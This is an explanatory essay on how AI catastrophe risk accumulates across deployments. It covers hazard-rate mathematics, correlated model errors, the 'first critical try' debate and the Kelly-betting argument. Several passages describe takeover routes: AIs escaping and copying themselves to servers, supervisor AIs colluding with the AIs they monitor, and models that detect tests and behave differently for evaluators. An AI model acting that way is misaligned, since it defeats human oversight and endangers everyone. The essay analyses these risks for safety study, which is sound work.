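# Cumulative catastrophe risk across many AI deployments and actors

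## How small risks add up

Cumulative catastrophe risk is the chance that at least one of many uses of a technology ends in catastrophe, an outcome from which humanity cannot recover. For AI, the usual examples are extinction and the permanent loss of control over AI systems. The risk accumulates because several companies train one model after another and run each model a vast number of times. Each deployment (any use of an AI system, inside or outside its developer's company) may carry only a tiny chance of catastrophe, but the combined risk grows with each one.

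Nobody has measured the risk of catastrophe per AI deployment, but suppose for illustration that it is 1 in 1,000. A hundred deployments would then carry a total risk of about 10%, a thousand would carry about 63%, and ten thousand would make a catastrophe almost certain.

Pessimists conclude that many deployments, each of which could be fatal, are worse than one. Optimists reply that people survive the early failures and learn enough from them to make later deployments safe. Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about whether risk per deployment falls faster than the number of deployments grows, and whether failures stay small enough to recover from.

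### From one deployment to many

If a single deployment has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that it passes without one is 1 − p. If deployments are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, these chances multiply. The chance that n deployments all pass is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that all pass is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

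When the total is small, adding the individual risks gives nearly the same answer as the exact calculation. A hundred risks of 0.1% add up to 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%. The sum is slightly high because it double-counts cases in which two deployments would both fail. For a thousand deployments the sum is 100%, which is useless as an estimate. The sum is still an upper limit on the total risk, even if the deployments are not independent.

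The n in the formula is the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which a failure could happen. A model that answers a billion requests in its first month could count as one release, a billion uses or a twelfth of a year, and the right unit depends on where the danger comes from. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) discuss a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of catastrophe. In this model, running the experiments sooner brings the danger forward but doesn't change the total. If danger instead builds up for as long as a hazardous technology exists, moving through the same stages of development faster lowers the total.

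A continuous risk can be described by its hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of exposure, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all the exposure gives the cumulative hazard, H. To convert H to a probability, we can divide the period into very short slices. If the hazard rate is h during a slice of length s, the chance of surviving that slice is 1 − hs, which is almost equal to e^(−hs) when s is tiny, where e is about 2.718. Surviving the whole period means surviving every slice, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. The chance of survival is therefore e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

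*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI should advance, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. The two numbers are close when H is small, but H is not a probability and can exceed 1. An H of 1 means a 63% chance of catastrophe, and an H of 3 means a 95% chance.

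A constant hazard rate can describe fairly well how real AI systems fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, to examine how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed tasks of different lengths. A model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The fit is rough. The model predicts that an agent can manage tasks about a third as long if it must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, but the measured ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,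 the best agent in that early-2025 data.

You can rerun an agent that fails a task, but a catastrophe is what probability theorists call an absorbing state, one that a system can't leave once it enters. Standard examples are bankruptcy for a gambler and extinction for a species. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI catastrophe as an absorbing loss of human control, with e^(−H) as the probability of getting through the period without it. Averages are a poor guide to such risks. If a factory machine breaks on one day in a hundred, its owner can cover the losses with earnings from the other days. An absorbing state leaves no later good days to make up the loss, which is also why a gambler who keeps staking everything on favourable bets ends up ruined.

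Most AI failures are far from catastrophic, and people can repair the damage and change what they do next. But if losses have a heavy tail, where a few huge losses make up much of the total, a run of small losses is poor evidence about the largest. The formulas apply to deployments whose failure would be a catastrophe, which some writers call critical tries. People disagree about how many of these there will be.

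### When survival is possible for ever

If every deployment carries the same risk of catastrophe, however small, the chance of survival falls toward zero as deployments accumulate. It halves about every 693 deployments at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about every 693,000 at a risk of 1 in a million. A lower constant risk therefore only delays catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the present state of technology carries any hazard, a civilisation that froze technology there would keep that hazard permanently and eventually succumb to it.

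So the risk per try has to fall fast enough to keep the chance of surviving every try from shrinking towards zero. If the nth try carries a risk of 0.1/n, the first carries 10%, the second 5%, the third 3.3%, and the thousandth only 1 in 10,000. Yet the chance of surviving them all is about 47% after a thousand tries and 24% after a million, and it halves with every further thousandfold increase. If the risk instead falls with the square of the number of tries, as 0.1/n², the first three tries carry risks of 10%, 2.5% and 1.1%, and the chance of survival levels off at about 84%.

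The two series differ in whether their risks have a finite sum. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows past any limit, though very slowly, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. An endless series of independent risks, none of them certain to be fatal, leaves a chance of survival if and only if the risks have a finite sum.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), where p is the risk on a single try. The chance of surviving every try is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point in the series add up to less than one half. The chance of failing after that point is no larger than their sum, so the chance of surviving all those later tries is better than one half. Only finitely many tries come before that point, and each has some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving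 the whole series is greater than zero. Likewise, in the continuous version, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, survival is possible only if the area under the curve of the hazard rate is finite.

A finite sum can still make catastrophe very likely. An H of 5, for example, leaves a survival chance of 0.7%. And nobody will deploy AI systems infinitely many times, so the sum that matters is the one over the deployments that take place. The infinite case is mainly useful for showing whether risk is falling fast enough to keep the total finite.

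The sum is also finite if the series of risks ends. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* counts hazard in its main scenario only until AI dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. It assumes that the danger ends there, for example because such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. This is a large assumption, and without it H must also include all the hazard that comes afterwards.

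### Growing use against falling risk

AI use is growing, so a falling risk per use is not enough. Suppose exposure grows at a continuous rate g while the hazard per unit of exposure falls at a rate d. After t years exposure has multiplied by e^(gt), hazard per unit has shrunk by the factor e^(−dt), and the total hazard per year is the starting rate times e^((g − d)t). If d is larger than g, this total declines, and adding it up over all future time gives

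H = starting rate ÷ (d − g).

If the risk per use falls only as fast as use grows, the yearly hazard stays constant, and a catastrophe becomes almost certain over enough time. If the risk per use falls more slowly, the yearly hazard rises even though each use keeps getting safer. For example, when use doubles every year, the risk per use must more than halve every year for the yearly hazard to fall.

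In the table, the hazard starts at 1% a year and exposure grows by 65% a year (g = 0.5). Each row shows the probability of catastrophe under a different rate of safety improvement.

| Yearly fall in hazard per use | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (d = 0.6) | 6% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 39% (d = 0.5) | 9.5% | 39% | certain |
| 33% (d = 0.4) | 16% | over 99.9% | certain |

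After ten years, the risks in the three rows are still similar. In each row, the most likely outcome by far is no catastrophe, so a decade without one would be little evidence of which row is correct. The total risk also depends heavily on how far d exceeds g. It is 9.5% when the difference is 0.1, but 63% (H = 1) when the difference is only 0.01.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a related example with slower, non-exponential growth. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while a separate safety factor, which follows its own schedule, reduces the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)^(−2). The cumulative hazard, H, is then 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1, and infinite for k of 1 or more. At k = 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%; at k = 0.9, H is 10 and survival is very unlikely. If the dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on its original schedule, the chance of survival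 can therefore fall to zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's overall argument favours progress more than this example suggests. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and everything that affects it speeds up by the same proportion, then faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, and the cumulative risk falls or stays the same. They also argue that the hazard rate can rise for a while and then fall, because as people grow richer they value extra consumption less and their future more, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that, once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

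How far this applies to AI depends on whether anyone acts as the planner. The 2024 version allows that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough, or if the act of advancing is itself dangerous. It also accepts Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted, and seldom defended, the claim that a dangerous period will give way to a safe one. Safety work has to keep d larger than g for as long as use grows, because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

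Estimates of d can also mislead. Ord notes that if a group mixes members with different constant hazard rates, the group's overall rate appears to fall over time because the members with higher rates tend to drop out first. For example, if half of a hundred AI products have a 10% chance each year of a failure that forces their withdrawal, and the other half have a 1% chance, the average in the first year is 5.5%. After twenty years, the average among the products still in use is about 2.2%, although no product has become safer. Users of the remaining products face a lower average risk, but the decline does not establish that developers have learned to make new products safer.

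### Independent risks and shared causes

Multiplying the survival chances of separate deployments assumes that their risks are independent. Suppose twenty AI systems each have a 5% chance of being fatally flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system is fatally flawed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But if all twenty come from the same training method, and the 5% is the chance that the method itself is fatally flawed, then either every system has the flaw or none does, and the total chance of catastrophe is still 5% after the twentieth deployment.

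Engineers have names for the two kinds of uncertainty involved. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Uncertainty about the roll of a die is aleatory, but uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, and it gives a reason to treat all the rolls as connected. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent without the modeller noticing. Uncertainty about the twenty independent flaws is aleatory, so far as anyone can predict them, while the doubt about the training method is epistemic.

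A LessWrong post on the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI risk considers an imaginary system called SketchyBot. Its writer had earlier claimed that if running SketchyBot for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60). The writer retracts that claim in the post, because the 5% may be the chance that we live in an unlucky world, where SketchyBot kills everyone on the first day, rather than a lucky one, where it is harmless. In that case, running it for five years is no riskier than running it for a month.

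Commenters rightly clarified that the calculation requires independence, which can come from ignorance as well as from chance. One imagined a well-meaning system that goes wrong on 1% of possible questions, with nobody knowing which. Although that uncertainty is about a fixed fact, the risk compounds because each new question is a separate chance of hitting one of the 1%. Another commenter, who worked in software operations, observed that most of the danger in a new system tends to come when someone first switches it on.

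The hazard rate accounts for this because it is defined as the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. With SketchyBot, that chance is 5% in the first month and zero in the second, because we only reach a second month if SketchyBot is safe. Multiplying the survival chances (0.95 × 1 × 1 and so on) gives the correct 95%. The error was to apply the first month's 5% to later months. Uncertainty about the hazard itself can cause a similar error. If H is equally likely to be 0 or 2, using its average of 1 suggests a 63% risk, but averaging the probabilities of catastrophe for the two values gives 43%.

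A shared cause does not guarantee a low total risk. The risk stays at 5% only if the flaw shows itself at once, and according to the LessWrong post, a dangerous system might behave well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. New training methods can also introduce new flaws. If each of twenty generations of AI has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the total risk is again 64%, however many copies of each generation are running. Individual deployments usually add their own risks to the shared one. With an independent 0.1% risk per deployment on top of the shared 5%, the total is 7% after twenty deployments and 65% after a thousand.

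A shared cause also makes systems more likely to fail together. If twenty systems each have a 5% risk of failing, the chance that all twenty fail is negligible when the risks are independent, but 5% when they all come from one shared flaw. A shared cause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe if a single failure is enough to cause one, but raises it enormously if many systems must fail at once, for instance an AI and all the other AIs that are supposed to watch it.

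In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found much the same. In one of these studies, a majority vote among programs written by five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

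Models from different companies share mistakes outside programming too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give a third. The researchers then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20% got none. Assuming independence is most misleading for systemic failures like this, which happen only when every firm rejects the same person.

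The tendency seems to strengthen as models improve. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, even across companies. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, report the same for seven models that made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. If the remainders have variance v and average correlation r, the variance of their average over N models is (1 − r)v/N + rv. Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the variance can't fall below rv. In their data, rv was about half of v.

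The two studies differ on whether models from the same developer are more likely to err together. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had only 21 pairs of models. Kim and colleagues had thousands of pairs and did find that models from one company err together more often, and their larger sample deserves more weight. Even so, using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. All this evidence concerns quiz answers, hiring and trades. A disposition to escape human control could be more or less correlated across models than these behaviors are.

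People can also make attempts depend on one another by reacting to what they see. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, gives the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for n groups of AI systems and calls it naive for this reason. A developer who catches a system trying to copy itself off the company's servers will not carry on as before. In the report's deliberately extreme version, the developer withdraws every system after the first catch. Once a system has made a serious attempt, the risk is then the chance that some attempt succeeds before any is caught. This equals the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it either succeeds or is caught. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, gets caught 49% of the time and otherwise fails unnoticed, the risk is 2%, however many attempts the systems would have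 gone on to make. A hundred independent attempts with no reaction would give a risk of 63%.

This is the optimists' case in its simplest mathematical form, and Clymer and colleagues themselves point out its limits. A system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards and do better next time, so they suggest allowing systems some practice attempts in testing before estimating their chance of success. The calculation also depends on attempts coming one after another. If many systems act at once, the developer can't respond to the first failure before the last attempt is over, and a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, bring the risk back to 63%.

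## One fatal try or many: the argument between Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith

A developer can respond to a failed escape attempt only while people are still in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a single failure could end human control. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned.

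Yudkowsky accepted that developers can gather plenty of information from weaker systems, but he doubted that enough of it would carry over to stronger ones. An AI that can't overpower its makers has little to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. He also expected many problems to first appear in systems that are already dangerous. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would take about a hundred years to work out which ideas succeed.

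### One-shot projects with repeatable parts

Some readers took this to mean that experiments before the critical try are useless. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replied that a project can be one-shot even though people can retry many of its parts. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get one chance at the company because the money eventually runs out.

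One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned enough from earlier probes to get this one nearly to Mars, and it could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

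Yudkowsky also describes the Viking 1 lander, which could receive software repairs by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and no further repair could reach it. One commenter objected that more careful checking on the ground could have caught the mistake. That seems right, and it makes Viking a weaker example of unavoidable novelty than the Mars Observer, though it still shows how an error can destroy the means of correcting errors.

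His example from war is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commands thought possible, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. Commenters pointed out that the Line was meant to push any attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it with its flank protected. France lost because a second German force cut through the Ardennes and encircled the Allied armies, a danger that had come up in war games but that the high command had disregarded. If anything, the correction helps Yudkowsky's argument, since the forts more or less did their job and France still fell.

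A stronger objection is that having only one attempt makes failure final but doesn't make it likely. Germany's invasion was also a single attempt, and it worked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with a bottle of water. Your first sip is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but you drink it anyway because poison is so improbable. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after working up to it in settings where failure was less serious. Carlsmith concludes that the real worry about AI is that people can't learn enough from low-stakes settings to be confident in the high-stakes one.

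### What earlier tries can teach

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that there will be a first critical try but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn before it. He expected alignment research to progress much as other research does. Researchers can build small models that fail in the ways they fear, he argued, and can study in advance even the problem of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. He saw no reason to expect a sudden leap from weak to strong systems, because developers keep training as capability rises, and he thought AIs would greatly speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

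Christiano himself acknowledged that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they can go on to build dangerous systems with the problem still unsolved. When a bridge falls down, by contrast, engineers have to find out why before anyone will pay for another. He thought this difference made the institutional problem vastly harder but left the scientific one much the same.

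The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and doubts that there will be a single critical try. He argues that general AI systems already exist and are too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will get many attempts at aligning such systems before AIs outmatch everyone else. He expects successive waves of AI to take on more control gradually. Developers can release an imperfect system, watch it fail and fix the next version, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot and the chatbot's alter ego, Sydney.

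In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Barnett asked whether every threat of extinction would count as one-shot. If the term only means that extinction is irreversible, he wrote, it adds nothing. One reply defined a critical try as one that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. By that definition, an approaching asteroid mainly imposes a deadline, because people can send another mission if the first fails to deflect it and there is time left. A misaligned superintelligence, however, could stop its makers from building a replacement.

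This answers the complaint about the word, but it doesn't answer Barnett's gradualism. I think a sceptic has to take gradualism seriously as a claim about the world.

Gradual change is safe only if people can correct mistakes faster than the danger grows. In 1940, German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

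Spaceflight gives a rough idea of how far lessons carry over. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, discussed cubesats, very small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to around 20%. The commenter attributed most of the drop to some companies launching many copies of one design and to newcomers being able to buy parts that had already flown, and guessed that well over half of truly naive first attempts still fail. Practice helped most where the next launch closely resembled the last one, so the comparison favours Christiano only to the extent that new AI models resemble old ones.

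Unlike a satellite, an AI model can also sometimes tell when it is being tested. Christiano raised this problem himself in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a system will behave after release.

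The same lectures show that someone can expect to learn a lot from early tries and still think the risk is high. Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and nobody could stop them, which would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year.

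In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put his estimate for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He expected better grading of models' work, and fixes for models that cheat on their tasks, to help for the next few generations. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If these estimates are right, developers can learn from successive models but may have very little time left to do so.

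### Four routes to takeover

The number of critical tries depends on what a takeover would require. Carlsmith ties the idea of a critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AIs have once they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. He describes four ways AIs could gain such an advantage, and the number of critical tries is quite different across them.

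In the simplest case, one AI could take over without help from other AIs. Every AI with that much power is then a critical try, because one bad choice by any of them is enough for a takeover. The total risk therefore grows with the number of such systems, unless they share the same flaws. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid this situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system.

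However, much of that strength may come from other AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose work no human understands might take another AI. No AI could then take over alone, but the defenders and supervisors might take over together with the AIs they are meant to check. The risk would depend on whether the whole group would join in, so adding another AI doesn't necessarily add another critical try. It may even make a takeover harder, if the new AI would refuse to take part. Carlsmith suggests preventing AIs from coordinating, for example by denying them private channels, but doubts that this would work on highly superintelligent ones.

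AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war, a natural disaster, or one AI's visible grab for power might give many of them an opening at once. If humanity couldn't recover from many grabs for power within a short period, each such crisis would be a critical try for all the AIs then in use. A few calm years would then be poor evidence of safety, since they might include no such crisis.

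Over a longer period, AIs could overwhelm people without any common trigger. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and copying itself onto servers in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. People can recover from each escape if they clean up after it in time, and catastrophe follows only if AIs escape faster than people can clean up. This scenario comes closest to Barnett's gradual picture. No single try is obviously the critical one, and the speed of repair matters more than the safety of any one release.

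Carlsmith adds that people may not know when a critical try is under way. A developer who has released a hundred models without disaster can't say how many of them, if any, could have taken over.

### After the first critical try

Surviving one critical try doesn't end the danger, because someone may then build a more powerful AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several critical tries during a period in which each generation of AI builds the next. An aligned generation can still produce a misaligned successor. In his comment on *Irretrievability*, he noted that two independent critical tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, bring the total chance of failure above half (56%). He put the chance at 80% or 90% if companies carry on as planned, after also allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, the race between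 companies. His overall estimate of doom is lower, because governments might agree on rules that change those plans.

Kokotajlo expects the series to end, because he thinks very capable AIs will eventually find a method of alignment that works for every later generation. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also expects a finite number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that can manage the remaining risk. Another commenter argued that AIs will keep redesigning themselves long after people have stopped contributing, so each generation of well-meaning AIs would have to build well-meaning successors without a mistake. If the series never ends, survival requires the risks from all the rounds to add up to a finite total.

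### A model of practice before danger

Suppose that people learn enough from every try, whether survivable or critical, to cut the next try's risk by 10%. The first m tries are survivable, and an endless series of critical ones follows. The jth critical try carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.9^(m+j), and the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly that overall chance depends on practice.

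| Survivable tries first (m) | Risk on first critical try | Chance of surviving the first three | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 86% | 57% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 98% | 94% |

People very probably succeed if they get forty survivable tries, but almost certainly fail with no practice, even though each critical try they survive makes the next one safer. In the middle row, a developer facing a 5.5% risk on the first critical try might feel fairly well prepared, yet the total risk is 43%, and most of it comes from later tries. If there were only three critical tries, as there might be under Marks's or Kokotajlo's assumptions, the total risk would be 14%.

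The results change so quickly because, after m survivable tries, the risks of all the critical tries add up to 4.5 × 0.9^m. About seven more survivable tries halve that sum. Slower learning also has a large effect. If each try cuts the risk by 5% instead of 10%, the chance of survival with forty survivable tries falls from 94% to 29%.

So far the model assumes that we learn as much from a harmless failure as from a critical try, which is the assumption that Yudkowsky disputes. To allow for partial transfer, we can count each survivable try as a fraction t of a critical one. The risk on the jth critical try is then 0.5 × 0.9^(tm+j), and the chance of surviving them all changes as follows.

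| Share of each lesson that transfers (t) | After 20 survivable tries | After 40 survivable tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 94% |
| 50% | 19% | 57% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Someone who believes in full transfer would put the chance of survival after forty practice tries at 94%, while someone who believes in a quarter would put it at 19%, even if they agree on the number of tries, the speed of learning and the danger of an unprepared attempt. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued without using numbers in his comments on *Irretrievability* that the disagreement is about how much transfers, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples can't settle the amount. Marks lists three things that decide how much preparation helps, which closely match the model's parameters: the time available with weaker AIs (m), how well people use it (the 10%), and how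 similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones (t).

More practice can make up for a low t. Reaching a 90% chance of survival takes 36 survivable tries with full transfer and 143 with one-quarter transfer. Yudkowsky's other worry in *AGI Ruin* was about problems that never appear in survivable systems, which more practice on those systems can't address. Suppose that a fifth of the initial risk comes from such problems, and that people start learning about them only on the first critical try. Forty survivable tries, with full transfer of everything else, then give a 38% chance of survival, and further practice can't raise it above 40%. If the hidden share is a tenth, the maximum is 63%.

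Christiano replied in 2022 that researchers can deliberately produce many of these problems in systems too weak to do serious harm. Each success exposes some risk that would otherwise stay hidden, so developers can reduce it with practice. They can check whether the lessons carry over from one generation of systems to the next while failures are still survivable, but success there doesn't establish that the lessons will carry over to the first system capable of taking over.

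Kokotajlo suggests making the "first critical try" less of a first and less critical. Realistic tests that an AI can't recognise as tests would make it less of a first, which in the model means a higher t. Monitoring and backup safeguards could make it less critical by letting people survive a failure and learn from it. In the model with twenty survivable tries and full transfer, making the first ten critical tries survivable raises the chance of getting through the rest from 57% to 83%.

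## Betting everything repeatedly: the Kelly argument about AI

The blogger Scott Alexander used an argument from gambling that also aims to keep failures survivable. His *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023) responded to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared fear of AI with the campaigns against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Alexander agreed that those campaigns did harm and that new technology is usually an excellent bet. But he argued that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything on one bet, which a sensible gambler never does, however good the odds.

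The Kelly in his title is John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who worked out in 1956 how much gamblers should stake when the odds favour them.

### How a gambler with good odds goes broke

Suppose a gambler keeps betting one dollar at even money, winning each bet with probability p, and stops only when the money is gone. Let r be the chance of ever falling one dollar below the starting sum. With probability 1 − p, the gambler loses the first bet and is already a dollar down. Otherwise the gambler is a dollar up and must fall by one dollar twice to end up a dollar below the start, which has probability r². So r = (1 − p) + pr².

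A gambler who keeps betting one dollar at even money on a fair coin, against a casino that can't run out of money, will eventually go broke, however much they start with. This result is known as gambler's ruin. If the gambler instead has a 75% chance of winning each bet, the probability of ever falling a dollar behind drops from 1 to 1/3, and someone who starts with ten dollars goes broke with probability (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. Good odds can therefore make an endless game survivable, as long as each loss is small compared with the gambler's wealth.

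A gambler who stakes everything on each bet is ruined by a single loss. If each bet has a 75% chance of doubling the stake, expected wealth grows by 50% a round, so ten rounds turn one dollar into about $58 on average. But the gambler has only a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of winning all ten bets and holding $1,024, and is otherwise left with nothing.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, described a gambler who gets early baseball results over an unreliable private wire. Betting everything on each tip maximises the gambler's expected capital, but if the betting never stops, it ends in ruin with probability one. Kelly instead had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long game with a 75% chance of winning, about three-quarters of the bets win, so wealth grows by a typical factor of

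(1 + f)^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25 per round.

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 0.75/(1 + f) = 0.25/(1 − f), so the best f is 0.5. At even money, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per round | Typical long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% (Kelly) | 25% | 14% |
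| 75% | 37.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | eventual ruin |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but typical growth peaks when the gambler stakes half of their wealth. Above a stake of about 84%, their wealth shrinks towards zero over repeated bets, even though each bet has a positive expected return.

### From coins to technologies

Kelly also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should choose the bet with the highest expected return, because a loss costs him only that week's dollar. Most technologies are like this. A bad medicine harms the people who take it, its maker withdraws it, and society can still try the next one. Even a series of serious failures can be worth it if the successes are good enough.

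A technology that could cause a catastrophe puts the whole future at stake, which makes Kelly's rule almost too strict to use. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule rejects any bet that might lose everything, however tiny the chance or large the prize. It would even forbid crossing a street, which has some minuscule chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war. Alexander's argument therefore needs a threshold below which risk can be ignored, and Kelly's mathematics doesn't provide one.

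The Kelly argument also needs a smaller stake to be available, since Kelly listed control over the size of the bet as an essential requirement of his theory. AI research consists of thousands of projects, and when people can repair a system's failures, as with chess programs and image generators, developers can bet a little, see how it goes and then bet more. That is a fair reply to Alexander about such systems, but on a critical try a better design lowers the chance of losing without reducing the loss. Developers can make that bet smaller only by limiting what the system can do, so that people could recover if it turned out to be hostile.

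### Precaution against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) turns similar mathematics into a rule for public policy. The usual precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, and critics complain that it can block almost anything. Taleb and colleagues apply it only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, and leave smaller dangers to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

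Their main argument is that if a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 seems reasonable, the next one will too, and someone who accepts every such risk eventually goes bust. This follows only if the risks don't shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. They add that people can't learn about ruin by waiting for evidence, because the first clear evidence would be the ruin itself.

Taleb and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent ruin is an infinite harm that no finite benefit can outweigh. But refusing a technology may also carry some chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic that the technology could have stopped. If both choices risk infinite harm, the calculation can't rank them, and we still have to compare the probabilities of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations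 that life on Earth has survived for three billion years, but AI has no comparable record.

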